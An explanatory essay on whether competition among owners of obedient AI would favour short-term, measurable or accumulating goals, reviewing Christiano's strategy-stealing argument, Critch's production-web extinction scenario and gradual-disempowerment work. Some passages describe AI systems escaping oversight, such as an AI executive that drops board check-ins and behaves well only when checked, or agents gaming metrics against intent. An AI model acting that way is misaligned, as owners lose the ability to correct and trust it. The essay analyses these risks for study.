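# Would competition favour short-sighted owners of obedient AI?

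## The claim and the concepts it uses

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Most accounts of how advanced AI could end badly begin with a failure of alignment, in which a system pursues a goal that nobody gave it and its owners cannot stop it. A smaller literature covers what could go wrong even if alignment succeeds. If every AI system faithfully served its owner, the owners would still compete with one another, and the winners might be those whose requests are bad for everyone else.

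Suppose two firms sell the same product and run equally capable, equally obedient AI. The owner of one, the profit firm, tells its AI to raise this year's profit. The owner of the other, the twenty-year firm, tells its AI to leave the firm's customers better off in twenty years. At the end of the year the profit firm has more money than the twenty-year firm. It spends that money on computing power and factories, so it starts the next year larger and keeps growing in the same way. If the same thing happens among thousands of firms, and among states that differ in a similar way, then after some decades most of the world's resources serve goals whose results come soon and show up in the accounts. Society has drifted, although no AI disobeyed anyone and few people, perhaps not even the profit firm's owner, wanted this outcome.

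### Where the claim comes from

The usual starting point is Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It begins with trial and error, which works well for goals that someone can check easily and soon. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. The essay draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between increasing wealth on paper and increasing real control over resources. Institutions already lean towards goals they can score, and machine learning widens the gap between those goals and the rest, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for anything that has a score.

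In *What failure looks like*, this goes on for years while people get richer and argue about whether anything is wrong. Corporations that deliver value "as measured by profit" end up manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators. People notice the problems and patch them, until the system becomes too complicated to patch. Some states try to slow down, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". The claim about the two firms comes from this last point, which the essay supports with neither a model nor an example. The essay is mostly about measurement and discusses competition only in passing.

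This difference matters for what counts as an objection. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) answers the essay with a story about George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented the simplex algorithm, a fast method for linear optimisation problems. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet, and the first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next run prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. The story has some force against the worry about bad measures, since people do notice absurd results and stop. It has much less force against the worry about competition, because Dantzig had no rival who stood to gain by following the plans he rejected.

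Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gave competition a more central role. Clarke asked why people would not reverse course once they saw the trend, and described five mechanisms that could lock it in. The first is "short-term incentives and collective action". Companies want profit and politicians want re-election, and some of them may see that AI aimed at these targets will do harm in the long run. But whoever abstains will probably fall behind and lose influence, because rivals will outcompete the company or voters will drop the politician, so abstaining works only if everyone does it together.

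Clarke's closest historical analogy is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, since the Musket Wars devastated the tribes that had no guns. But together the tribes lost control of much of the country, and in 1848 over 30% of it was sold for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Clarke treats such precedents as "far from decisive evidence". That seems right, because a firm that earns somewhat less than its competitors may face no threat comparable to that facing a tribe without muskets, which could be destroyed within years.

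Both posts also assume that nobody has solved alignment. *What failure looks like* introduces its scenarios as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", and Clarke makes the same assumption when saying that machine learning is especially good at measurable goals. (A footnote raises the worry that the outcome could occur even if alignment is solved, but leaves that for another time.) Dropping the assumption removes a good part of the original argument. In Christiano's story, the twenty-year firm can't get what it wants from its AI because nobody knows how to train a system towards a result that no one can measure. With obedient AI, the firm at least has a system that tries to achieve that result. If the firm still loses ground, much of the explanation has to lie outside the AI, in how soon the firm's work earns money and in what investors, customers and voters reward.

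A later paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that decision-makers will face pressure to replace people with AI, that those who resist will eventually lose their place to those who don't, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions does not solve this. Its main mechanism is different, though. It holds that economies and states serve people largely because they need people's work, so a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. That could happen even if all owners were alike and none gained on another. The claim about the two firms is narrower because it requires that owners differ and that the difference determines who grows.

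### Principals and obedient AI

In economics, a *principal* is a party on whose behalf someone else acts. An AI system's principal is the person, firm or state it works for. Treating a firm as one principal is a simplification, since its shareholders and managers may want different things, but it is good enough to state the problem.

Obedient AI, technically called intent-aligned AI, is AI that tries to do what its principal wants. This definition, from Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), concerns only motive. An assistant that buys you apples because it wrongly believes you prefer them to oranges is still aligned with you. Similarly, the twenty-year firm's AI can be fully obedient and still wrong about what will leave customers better off in twenty years, a question on which there is little data. Some of the measurement gap therefore remains with obedient AI, as a gap in skill.

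Christiano's definition also doesn't require the principal's goal to be good. An aligned system, by this definition, does try to clarify what its principal wants, and asks when asking is worth the annoyance. The profit firm's AI might well ask its owner whether anything matters beyond December. If the owner answers that many other things matter but that rivals like these leave no choice, the AI will go back to raising this year's profit and be as obedient as before.

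### What could cause the drift

If the economy fills up with AI that works for this year's profit, the simplest explanation is that most owners wanted that. Obedient AI gives people more of what they ask for, so owners who ask for short-term profit will get a lot of it, whether or not they face competition.

Another explanation is that owners act against what they want because of what they are paid for. An *incentive effect* is a change in what a given actor does because its rewards changed. One example comes from CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its numbers affected officers' promotion and pay, and officers under-reported crimes. Clarke cites a year in which reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers interviewed put the real fall at about 40%. The same officers presumably still wanted a safe city, but they behaved differently.

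*Selection* is a change in the make-up of a population that occurs because some members grow, survive or are copied more than others. It doesn't require anyone to behave differently. The agricultural revolution, another of Clarke's precedents, is partly a case of selection. Farming communities could support more people than foraging ones, and their political and military power let them displace the foragers, even though farming arguably made human lives worse for thousands of years. A band of foragers could reject farming and still lose its land. Other bands took up farming to avoid losing theirs, which was an incentive effect.

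Selection is any change in the make-up of the economy that would still happen if every existing firm's instructions to its AI stayed fixed. For example, the profit firm expands, the twenty-year firm closes, or a newcomer starts out with the profit firm's instructions. If the twenty-year firm's owner looks at the accounts and rewrites the instructions, that is an incentive effect. Clarke's mechanism contains both, since companies have a reason to use AI for short-term targets (incentive effect) and companies that refuse lose influence (selection). Evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other. A study in which managers cut research spending before an earnings report would show that incentives work, but not whether firms that refuse to do so shrink. The distinction also matters to a far-sighted owner, who can ignore an incentive by being stubborn but can't stop a rival from growing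 faster that way.

### When selection happens

Selection among principals requires three conditions. First, principals must differ in the relevant respect, because if every owner gives the same instruction there is nothing to select. Second, the difference must persist. If a firm's board switches from one aim to the other every two years, the firm has no lasting trait that growth could make more common. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) compares a firm's routines to genes for this reason, since they store what the firm knows how to do and evolve under selection pressure. Third, the difference must affect growth, meaning how fast the principal's resources increase.

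That last condition is harder to meet than it looks. The profit firm can earn more without growing faster, since it may pay all its profit out to shareholders. The twenty-year firm might attract loyal customers or patient investors and grow faster. Its owner could even tell the AI to copy the profit firm for nineteen years and spend the proceeds on customers in the twentieth. Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" relies on this sort of move. It holds that people with aligned AI can gain influence as effectively as any rival of similar size.

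*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a case among states that would meet all three conditions. Once AI and robots do most of the work, authoritarian countries could build up industry faster than democracies if they can sustain a higher savings rate or care less about environmental rules. Power would then shift towards them, even if the AI on both sides were perfectly obedient.

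Some recent models apply selection to the AI systems themselves, which is a different problem. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), alignment is the trait that spreads or dies out, and it can vanish once AI systems sustain their own growth without human help. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models AI agents that decide how much of their output to share with humans and how much to invest in expansion, and that update their guiding principles each round. According to the paper, the same analysis applies to other cases where principles conflict with competitive success, such as firms with environmental and social goals and governments that keep international agreements. Only that extension is relevant to obedient AI, because the AI's loyalty stays fixed while its owners' goals vary.

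### How shares change

The arithmetic of selection is short. Let a type's *growth factor* be its resources at the end of a year divided by its resources at the start, so that 5% growth is a factor of 1.05. Each type's resources get multiplied by its own growth factor. The total gets multiplied by the average growth factor, with each type weighted by its share at the start. Dividing one by the other gives

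new share = old share × own growth factor / average growth factor.

Suppose twenty-year firms and profit firms each hold half of all resources, with growth factors of 1.05 and 1.09. The average is 1.07. After one year the twenty-year firms hold 0.5 × 1.05 / 1.07, or about 49.1%, and the profit firms hold 0.5 × 1.09 / 1.07, or about 50.9%.

The shares have moved by less than one percentage point, but the effect compounds because the ratio between them grows by the same 3.8% every year. The profit firms hold about 68% of resources after twenty years and 90% after about 59. If they had started with 1%, they would need about 123 years to reach half. The twenty-year firms lose share but never shrink. After twenty years they own more than two and a half times what they started with, so an owner who looked only at the firm's own books would see steady growth.

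The formula holds for any population, so it can't be evidence for the claim. The only contentious matter is the growth factors, specifically whether the two types grow at different rates and whether they continue to do so as markets, laws and the firms themselves change. Testing the claim therefore means answering four questions.

- **Which trait does competition favour?** The profit firm's goal is nearer in time, easier to measure and quicker to turn into new capital than its rival's, and a firm can have any one of these traits without the others.
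- **How strongly?** A growth gap of four percentage points matters within a working life. A gap of a tenth of a point would take more than two thousand years to carry the faster type from half of all resources to 90%.
- **Over what period?** This depends on the overall pace of growth too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a capable humanoid robot could return 200% a year on its cost. At that rate, with returns added once a year, owners who reinvest everything triple their stock annually while owners who reinvest half of it double theirs. Starting from equal shares, the first group would pass 90% within six years.
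- **Does the outcome reverse?** A strategy that wins in most years can lose heavily in a bad one. If a crash at the end of year twenty cost the profit firms 53% of their resources and spared the others, the two types would be back to roughly equal shares.

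## The dispute among AI researchers over whether aligned AI can be outcompeted

If the twenty-year firm can copy its rival and spend the proceeds on customers later, caring about the distant future barely slows its growth, so selection does not favour the rival. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) claimed more generally that for any strategy an AI with its own goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of "flexible influence". This is influence, such as money or computing power, that its holders can decide how to use later.

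The essay builds on an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group copies whatever the AI does to gain influence. All hundred players are in the same position, so each should expect to end up with 1% of the total, which leaves people with 99%. The same argument applies if the rival is a profit firm.

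Profit firms might prefer to do business with each other, and twenty-year firms can imitate that only if there are enough other twenty-year firms to deal with. So a minority can't always copy the majority's strategies, even though the majority can copy the minority's, and this puts far-sighted owners at a disadvantage if they start out rare. Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption a good enough approximation, and most of his essay lists eleven ways it could fail.

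### Ways in which copying can fail

Christiano considers failure in AI alignment the most important failure. If every clever AI ends up wanting paperclips, building one is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. Assuming that AI is obedient removes most of this problem, including the milder version in which developers can train AI well only towards goals they can check.

Institutions have the same problem, and obedient AI doesn't obviously solve it. A manager can judge a sales team by its monthly sales, but nobody can properly judge a team meant to make customers better off in twenty years until those years have passed, so a bad team may survive for a long time. Christiano writes that if large groups of people work much better when they pursue short-term metrics, society might end up optimising "generalizations of short-term metrics". He says "generalizations" because he expects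 an exclusive focus on the short term to correct itself over the very long run. He ranked this problem below AI alignment because he thinks institutions are still considerably weaker than individual people, but he would worry about it more if alignment weren't an issue. The claim about the two firms sets alignment aside by assuming obedient AI, so this problem becomes one of the main concerns.

An owner who doesn't mind a small chance of catastrophe can also use profitable, risky methods that a careful rival won't copy. A group with 1% of resources could threaten to destroy the world unless the rest agree to an even split, and the majority couldn't make the same threat. Owners with simple, explicit goals may also find it easier to pool their efforts. Christiano doubted that recklessness or pooling would matter much, and had no strong view about threats.

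The last item most resembles the claim about the two firms. People care about many things besides their influence over the distant future. If they hold 99% of resources but commit only a tenth of that to long-run influence, while an AI with the other 1% commits all of it, the AI ends up with roughly 10% of the influence. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss, because the resources that people did commit grow as fast as the AI's, so their share stops falling.

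Whether the loss happens only once depends on how owners spend. Suppose two owners start with the same income, which grows in proportion to what they reinvest. One practises pure *accumulation*, reinvesting all her gains to acquire more. The other spends the same amount every year, equal to three quarters of his starting income. His spending soon becomes trivial next to his income, and the ratio of his income to hers settles at one quarter. But if he spends three quarters of his current income every year, he grows at a quarter of her rate, and his share shrinks towards nothing. The growth that a principal gives up each year by pursuing something other than accumulation is its *growth cost*. Christiano's argument works if the growth cost fades as the owner gets richer, but not otherwise.

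Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, called the point about a one-time loss "too glib". People might decide on reflection that the long term matters far more than they now think, in which case even a single loss of share could destroy much of the future's potential value. His larger objection was that an obedient AI that respects its user's short-term preferences also respects the user's mistakes, which a rival with better plans can exploit. Some strategies may be too subtle for the user to understand, let alone copy.

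Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant an instruction to make money and keep the owner in control of it, or better still, to acquire influence that the owner can use for anything. He did not mean instructions like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower help, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Christiano answered that those narrow systems were components for training, and that the AI people deployed would be much more capable. This seems a fair reply for owners who are happy to give a broad instruction and step back, but a much weaker one for owners who insist on understanding each decision. Two years later, the dispute turned to that second kind of owner.

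### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story in which competition among automated companies ends in human extinction. Software that helps managers make more profitable decisions turns out to be able to do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace their workers, giving them very generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods.

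The cheap goods make it hard to prove harm in court. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too important to daily life to stop. The companies then gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators that try to keep up, but the ending stays the same. In the version with regulators, some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, while strict countries either follow or lose significance. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that reaches its result regardless of who carries out which step. He gives the example of a group walking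 to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and that person catches up.

In the story, slow companies fall behind, which is a selection effect, and boards automate to avoid falling behind, which is an incentive effect. The story gives no figures for either. A later reviewer of the post found its general point very important but complained that the scenarios assume too efficient an economy. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object.

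In the discussion below the post, Christiano asked what any particular AI in the story was doing. He argued that a company with an aligned AI would also automate, join the same network of trades and produce just as efficiently. In his view, competition explains why such companies produce and save a lot, but not what their owners do with the proceeds. He asked what trade-off an aligned chief executive faces, and why it can't take the same actions to gather resources and still let shareholders decide how to use them.

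Critch answered with a story in which an automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly, and these check-ins keep it close to what the board wants. Then the board notices that the check-ins slow the company down and tells the AI to go ahead without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to do so anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

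Christiano replied that such a system is plainly misaligned, because it takes and keeps things that belong to its owners and behaves well only when they can check. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so an AI that is very slightly off in each decision could end up far from what its owners want.

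Another participant suggested that the two might disagree about how much work a check-in takes. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, a company that skipped it would be only slightly misaligned to begin with. If it took a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, skipping it would be much more serious.

With obedient AI, Christiano has the stronger argument, because an owner doesn't need check-ins to stop an obedient system from keeping the company's money. But the owner may still need them to explain what the money is for. An AI told to raise this year's profit has few further questions to ask, while one told to leave customers better off in twenty years may have many. If the owner takes a week to answer each one, the company with the longer-term goal will be slower than its rival even though its AI is obedient. This disadvantage is real but may be small, since the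 AI can ask most of those questions after it has made the money.

Another participant raised a problem with treating shareholders as the principal. A firm might increase its share price by poisoning the area where a shareholder lives, or by ruining another company in the same shareholder's portfolio. An AI that faithfully maximises the share price would then hurt the shareholders. The firm would be following the wrong instruction even if it had no competitors.

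### How much growth human values cost

By this point Critch and Christiano agreed that, in the long run, supporting people would take a tiny share of resources. Critch worried about the early years. He argued that entities whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to beat those that care about things like people having good relationships with their children.

Christiano thought they would win "very, very slowly". If the average saver reinvests 99% of income and he reinvests 95%, he said, his share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. That somewhat overstates the loss. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, his would grow about 6,900-fold, leaving him with 69% of his original share. He added that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

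The result depends heavily on the figure of 95%. In the same discussion, Christiano put the present global savings rate at only 25%. If a small owner reinvested a quarter of their income while everyone else reinvested everything, the owner's wealth would grow tenfold as the economy grew 10,000-fold, and their share would fall to a thousandth of its original size. Christiano doesn't expect people to go on saving so little, because a fast-growing economy can give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life for a small fraction of its initial wealth. If today's consumption takes 75% of output, the same consumption will take less than 1% once output has grown a hundredfold. But the early period matters to Critch because looking after people takes up most of what the economy produces before it has grown.

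For the long run, Christiano relied on an estimate by Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI. Shulman imagined two civilisations that start to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could keep pace by expanding at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies, and only then creating happy lives with the resources they had claimed.

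This plan slows a probe only by adding the weight of an instruction. A probe that can build copies of itself in another galaxy already needs an enormous store of information, and telling it to promote welfare later might increase that store by one part in a billion. The rest of the probe weighs far more than its data, so the instruction might slow the probe by a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, and random differences, such as a meteorite strike, would matter more.

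Even a trillionth would be decisive in a race that went on forever. But the universe is expanding, so probes can reach only galaxies within some billions of light years, and selection has limited time to work. Shulman also expected the probes' goals to change rarely, because computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors. The economist Robin Hanson, who had written about races to colonise space, agreed that the plan could succeed but said it needed a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

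The figure of one trillionth is an illustrative guess, and it covers only goals that can be postponed, unlike feeding people. The estimate therefore supports Christiano's view of the long run but doesn't settle his disagreement with Critch about the early years. It applies fairly well to the twenty-year firm, because much of what the firm wants for its customers can wait until year twenty.

### Whether rivals would reach a bargain

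In the 2021 discussion, Shulman argued that even if neglecting human values gave a large advantage early on, a few governments could stop anyone from using it. He noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies and have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers told them honestly where competition was heading, there are few enough of them that they could negotiate a deal, and they could make large sacrifices and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman made an exception for a world in which AI lets tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers can react.

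Critch was less confident, and gave a probability of at least 10% that two or more cultures would race each other this century into giving up control of their technology, and that this would end in human extinction. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't. Another participant described a war that starts because leaders put too much trust in loyal military AIs that are bad at bargaining. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough for leaders to hand it such decisions should also be able to forecast the danger.

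Critch also described how a race could escape notice. In his scenario, a subculture forms within one culture and puts efficient business above human values. It makes the whole culture slightly more productive, but never by enough at any one moment to alarm regulators. Other cultures then copy it to keep up. Christiano asked why the subculture would be better at gaining influence, since people who care about human flourishing can invest their money too. Critch's answer relied on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups whose members want the same thing coordinate better than groups with mixed values. Christiano considered this a totally different claim. It also has little to do with short-sightedness, because a group united behind a distant goal would have the same advantage.

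The remaining disagreement is over how much growth would be lost in the early years and whether rivals would strike a bargain in time. Shulman's case for a bargain is much weaker for the claim about the two firms than for Critch's story, because it depends on leaders fearing for their own lives. He compared the situation to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders act because they would die themselves, and contrasted it with getting the timing of climate policy right. A slow drift towards whatever shows up in the accounts looks much more like the climate case, because it wouldn't kill the leaders.

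In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that he thought people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they needed to be. Two countries in an arms race, for example, would both rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Better coordination can fix this, at least in principle, because nobody wants the bad result. In the second, one side wins because of what it values, and it has no reason to stop. Carlsmith's example is again locusts, which in his version burn resources for the sake of burning them. Suppose burning a whole galaxy gets you to the next one 1% faster. Even a being that wants only paperclips would sign a treaty against this, since it needs the galaxy for paperclips, but a locust wouldn't, because it wants to burn the galaxy anyway.

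Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn some resources too, where this made them noticeably faster, and to stop as the universe filled up. Carlsmith is less sure that this would be enough, though he says he's no expert on the physics. One reader of the talk estimated about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and concluded that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value.

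The claim about the two firms mostly concerns Carlsmith's first problem, because part of the claim is that few people want the outcome. Others can bargain with a profit firm's owner who would gladly slow down if they did. But selection can turn the first problem into the second. If a few owners want growth for its own sake and no agreement holds them back, their share of the economy grows each year, leaving fewer and fewer people to bargain with. Carlsmith's remedy for locusts is to prevent them from arising or becoming powerful, and he finds the amount of control this might require frightening.

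### Gradual disempowerment and the replies to it

Strategy-stealing protects people who have something to invest, but a worker with no savings can't copy the strategy of a company that owns a million robots. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, is mainly about people like this worker, whose influence depends on their work. Its conference version, *Position* (2025), predicts that machines will become more competitive than people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. People could then lose control in small steps, without any coordinated grab for power.

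The usual answer is that everyone could own index funds, or that states could tax AI and share the money. Defenders of the paper reply that a fund that tracks such an economy may be hard to build. One of the paper's authors also argued that most AI will be deployed by organisations, which serve people much less well than they appear to. AI that faithfully serves these organisations could therefore leave people with little say.

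The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls this the baseline scenario even if AI is aligned with its user, because people would voluntarily keep handing over more power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) guesses instead that such outcomes are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It argues that letting aligned AI make decisions could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that society might deal with the problems as they appear. A defender of the original paper asked who would deal with them. An AI adviser might say that the government needs massive reform but refuse to help carry it out, because it also has to obey that government.

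Another objection is that even if developers solve alignment, it may remain extremely expensive to verify that a particular system is aligned. A careful owner would pay for the tests, while a reckless one would launch without them. If both systems turned out to be obedient, the careful owner would have spent time and money for no benefit and fallen behind. Caution would then slow growth, and a far-sighted owner probably has more reason to accept that than Critch's impatient boards do.

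Richard Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) gives a broader reason to distrust low estimates of growth cost. The post doesn't discuss strategy-stealing, but it names Christiano and Shulman among the influential people who forecast AI using economic abstractions. Ngo argues that these abstractions capture the short-term benefits of efficiency, which are easy to measure, but miss the long-term benefits of autonomy. By autonomy he means, roughly, the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you.

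One of his examples is a tax on the value of land, which economists like because it doesn't discourage anyone from producing land. Suppose the tax on a plot is $20,000 a year. A supermarket there can easily pay it, but a community hall that takes in $15,000 a year has to close or move. Under a 20% income tax, the hall would owe at most $3,000. The cost of pursuing something other than profit therefore depends partly on tax law, and a rule that makes the economy more efficient can raise it.

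Ngo makes a similar point about trade between countries. Buying from the cheapest supplier made the United States richer, but it left even American military supply chains dependent on China. An owner who accumulates wealth now and decides later how to use it has to keep it in the meantime, and wealth that depends on a rival's goodwill may not last. Ngo concedes that the economic forecasters have done well over the last decade, for example in predicting the huge investment in AI. He suggests that economic factors might matter more while institutions are stable, and politics more over longer periods. A commenter on the post objected that a country can simply subsidise the industries it wants to keep. It would have to pay for those subsidies every year, but a rival that cared only about growth would also need secure supplies. The far-sighted country would fall behind only because of the extra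 protection that people and their communities need.

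## Short horizons, measurable goals and accumulation are different traits

In the example of the two firms, the owner of the profit firm asks only for this year's profit but then spends it on factories that take years to pay off. An owner who cared only about this year would take the money out instead. The profit firm grows because it reinvests, and its owner's short horizon, if anything, discourages reinvestment.

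The literature mixes these traits too. *What failure looks like* is about goals that are easy to measure, Clarke's first mechanism is about short-term incentives, and Critch worried about entities whose only plan is to acquire more resources. Many large companies fit all three descriptions, which may be why people treat the traits as one. But a principal's *time horizon* is how far ahead it considers consequences, while a *measurable goal* is one whose attainment someone can check easily and soon. A distant goal can still be measurable if progress shows along the way, as when managers who want a fund to be large in fifty years look up its value today.

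Every combination of the three traits exists:

| Horizon | Goal | Accumulates? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Measurable | Yes | A sovereign wealth fund, such as Norway's, that invests oil money for later generations |
| Long | Measurable | No | The campaign to eradicate smallpox, which spent its money and counted cases |
| Long | Hard to measure | Yes | A university endowment that grows in order to support scholarship for centuries |
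| Long | Hard to measure | No | Basic research |
| Short | Measurable | Yes | A chain that keeps opening shops to meet this year's sales target |
| Short | Measurable | No | A firm that sells its assets and pays the money out to shareholders |
| Short | Hard to measure | Yes | A manager who builds up a large department for the status it brings now |
| Short | Hard to measure | No | A town that spends its surplus on a street festival |

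The chain and the manager don't look far ahead, but they reinvest because somebody rewards them for growth today. Without that reward, a short-sighted principal has little reason to accumulate anything.

### Four principals

Suppose four principals start with 1 unit of capital each and earn 10% a year on what they own. The spender uses half its return on itself, so it grows 5% a year. The accumulator pays 1 percentage point of its return to its owner and reinvests the other 9. The giver pays its owner nothing but spends 3 points a year on something hard to measure, such as how well off its customers will be in twenty years. The postponer has the same goal as the giver, but for now it does what the accumulator does.

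| Principal | Growth per year | Capital after 50 years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spender | 5% | 11 | 6% |
| Accumulator | 9% | 74 | 39% |
| Giver | 7% | 29 | 16% |
| Postponer | 9% | 74 | 39% |

The spender, the only short-sighted owner, comes last. Economists have proved more general results in which patience wins. The giver and the postponer share a goal that is equally distant and equally hard to measure for both, but only the postponer keeps up with the accumulator. Owners fall behind the accumulator by spending now, whatever they spend the money on.

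The example oversimplifies this by giving all four the same return. If treating customers well made them stay longer and raised the giver's return to 12%, the giver would keep up with the accumulator. The spender would need a return of 18% to do the same.

The return also stays at 10% however much capital accumulates. The essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains why this hasn't been true so far. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when rich people save more, the return on each machine falls and wages rise. Once robots can do all the work, extra capital no longer needs workers to use it. According to the essay, nearly everything would then eventually belong to the people who were already wealthy at the transition, saved the most and invested for long-run returns. Accumulation would therefore tend to favour far-sighted owners over short-sighted ones.

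Large investors may also earn higher returns than small ones, as large American university endowments did between 1980 and 2010. In that case the giver would fall behind faster than the table shows. A steep tax on capital would slow the process, and a war or a wasteful heir could undo it.

### Goals that can't wait

Someone who postpones spending relies on the strategy-stealing assumption. Waiting is worthwhile if the price of what you want rises more slowly than your money grows. At 10% a year, money grows to 6.7 times its original amount in twenty years. Someone who wants to build a library should therefore wait the twenty years unless it will cost more than 6.7 times as much by then, or unless it matters that people can use it in the meantime.

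Some goals can't be put off until an owner is richer. No amount of money brings back an extinct species, or the people who died because a firm delayed a safety repair. An owner who cares about preventing irreversible harm has to spend money when the harm threatens, even while rivals are expanding.

Honest institutions also need constant upkeep. A regulator stays honest because people audit it, report bribes and refuse favours year after year. If it spends thirty years serving the companies it oversees, those companies will fight anyone who tries to reform it, and they will have more money to do so by then. The accumulator, too, needs honest courts and regulators to protect its property, but it grows fastest if somebody else pays to maintain them.

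Christiano raises a related case, in which people care about how they gain resources. A firm that refuses to deceive its customers can't put off being honest until it is rich. He thinks strong scruples like this probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them. He expects the effect to be small, but isn't confident.

### Goals that wait forever

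Goals that can wait raise a different problem, which is when to stop waiting. In year 50 the postponer could start to spend its 74 units, or wait another year and have 81. The same reasoning applies every year after that, until returns fall or the good's price starts to rise quickly. Shulman's space colonists had a natural time to stop, because they would run out of galaxies they could reach, but a firm has no such date unless its owner sets one.

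Until it spends, the postponer affects the world the same way the accumulator does. By year 50 the two own 78% of all the capital in the example, so the economy consists mostly of firms working to grow. The postponer's good intentions don't help the people who live through those fifty years.

The postponer may also stop wanting what it set out to buy. If it has a 2% chance of dropping its aim each year, the chance that it still has the aim after fifty years is about 36%. It may well drift towards making money for its own sake, since a firm that does nothing but make money for fifty years will probably hire and promote people who like making money.

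Obedient AI doesn't protect an owner's original aim from changing, because it follows new wishes as faithfully as old ones. Christiano points out that if an AI's goal is whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect the AI by persuading the owner. He worries less about aims that change from one generation to the next, partly because he thinks later generations may be wiser. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within sixty years, which would make handing power to the next generation optional. An owner could then order an AI to keep to the original aim after the owner's death, which would also preserve any mistake in that aim.

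### What a hard-to-measure goal costs

Even a patient principal has to learn how to get what it wants, and this takes longer when results are slow to appear. Over twenty years, a firm that sees the result of each attempt after three months can make 80 attempts, one after another, while a firm whose results take twenty years sees the result of only one.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include this delay in a formula for what it costs a person to check a piece of work:

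cost of checking = expert's wage × delay before the result shows / expert's experience.

The delay before a result is known is a few milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches, and years for a venture capital investment. It adds to the cost of checking even if nobody spends that time checking, because whoever approved the work is responsible for it until the result is known. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can often predict the result. If an expert with twice the experience earns the same wage, checking costs half as much, but if that expert earns three times the wage, checking costs 50% more.

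Slow results also weaken a principal's control over the people who work for it, because a bad team can go unnoticed for years. Obedient AI removes most of this problem. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, much of the danger comes from AI agents that meet their metrics but violate what people intended. An obedient AI doesn't try to do this, so its owner doesn't need a metric to keep it honest. The owner may still have to monitor human staff and suppliers, and still has to find out whether the AI is obedient.

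The first problem still leaves a gap in skill, although an AI might need to see fewer results than a person would. It could simulate the outcome, apply skills from tasks with quick results, or find early signs of success that people overlook. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to keep producing data on things that nobody could measure before. But the profit firm's AI can do all this too, and it had a shorter wait for results to begin with.

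Slow learning would probably reduce growth less than it first appears. A giver that is bad at helping its customers achieves less with the 3 points it spends each year, but it still grows 7%. Slow learning lowers its growth only if it spends more to make up for its failures, or if customers would have paid for better help. The works discussed here don't estimate how large these effects are.

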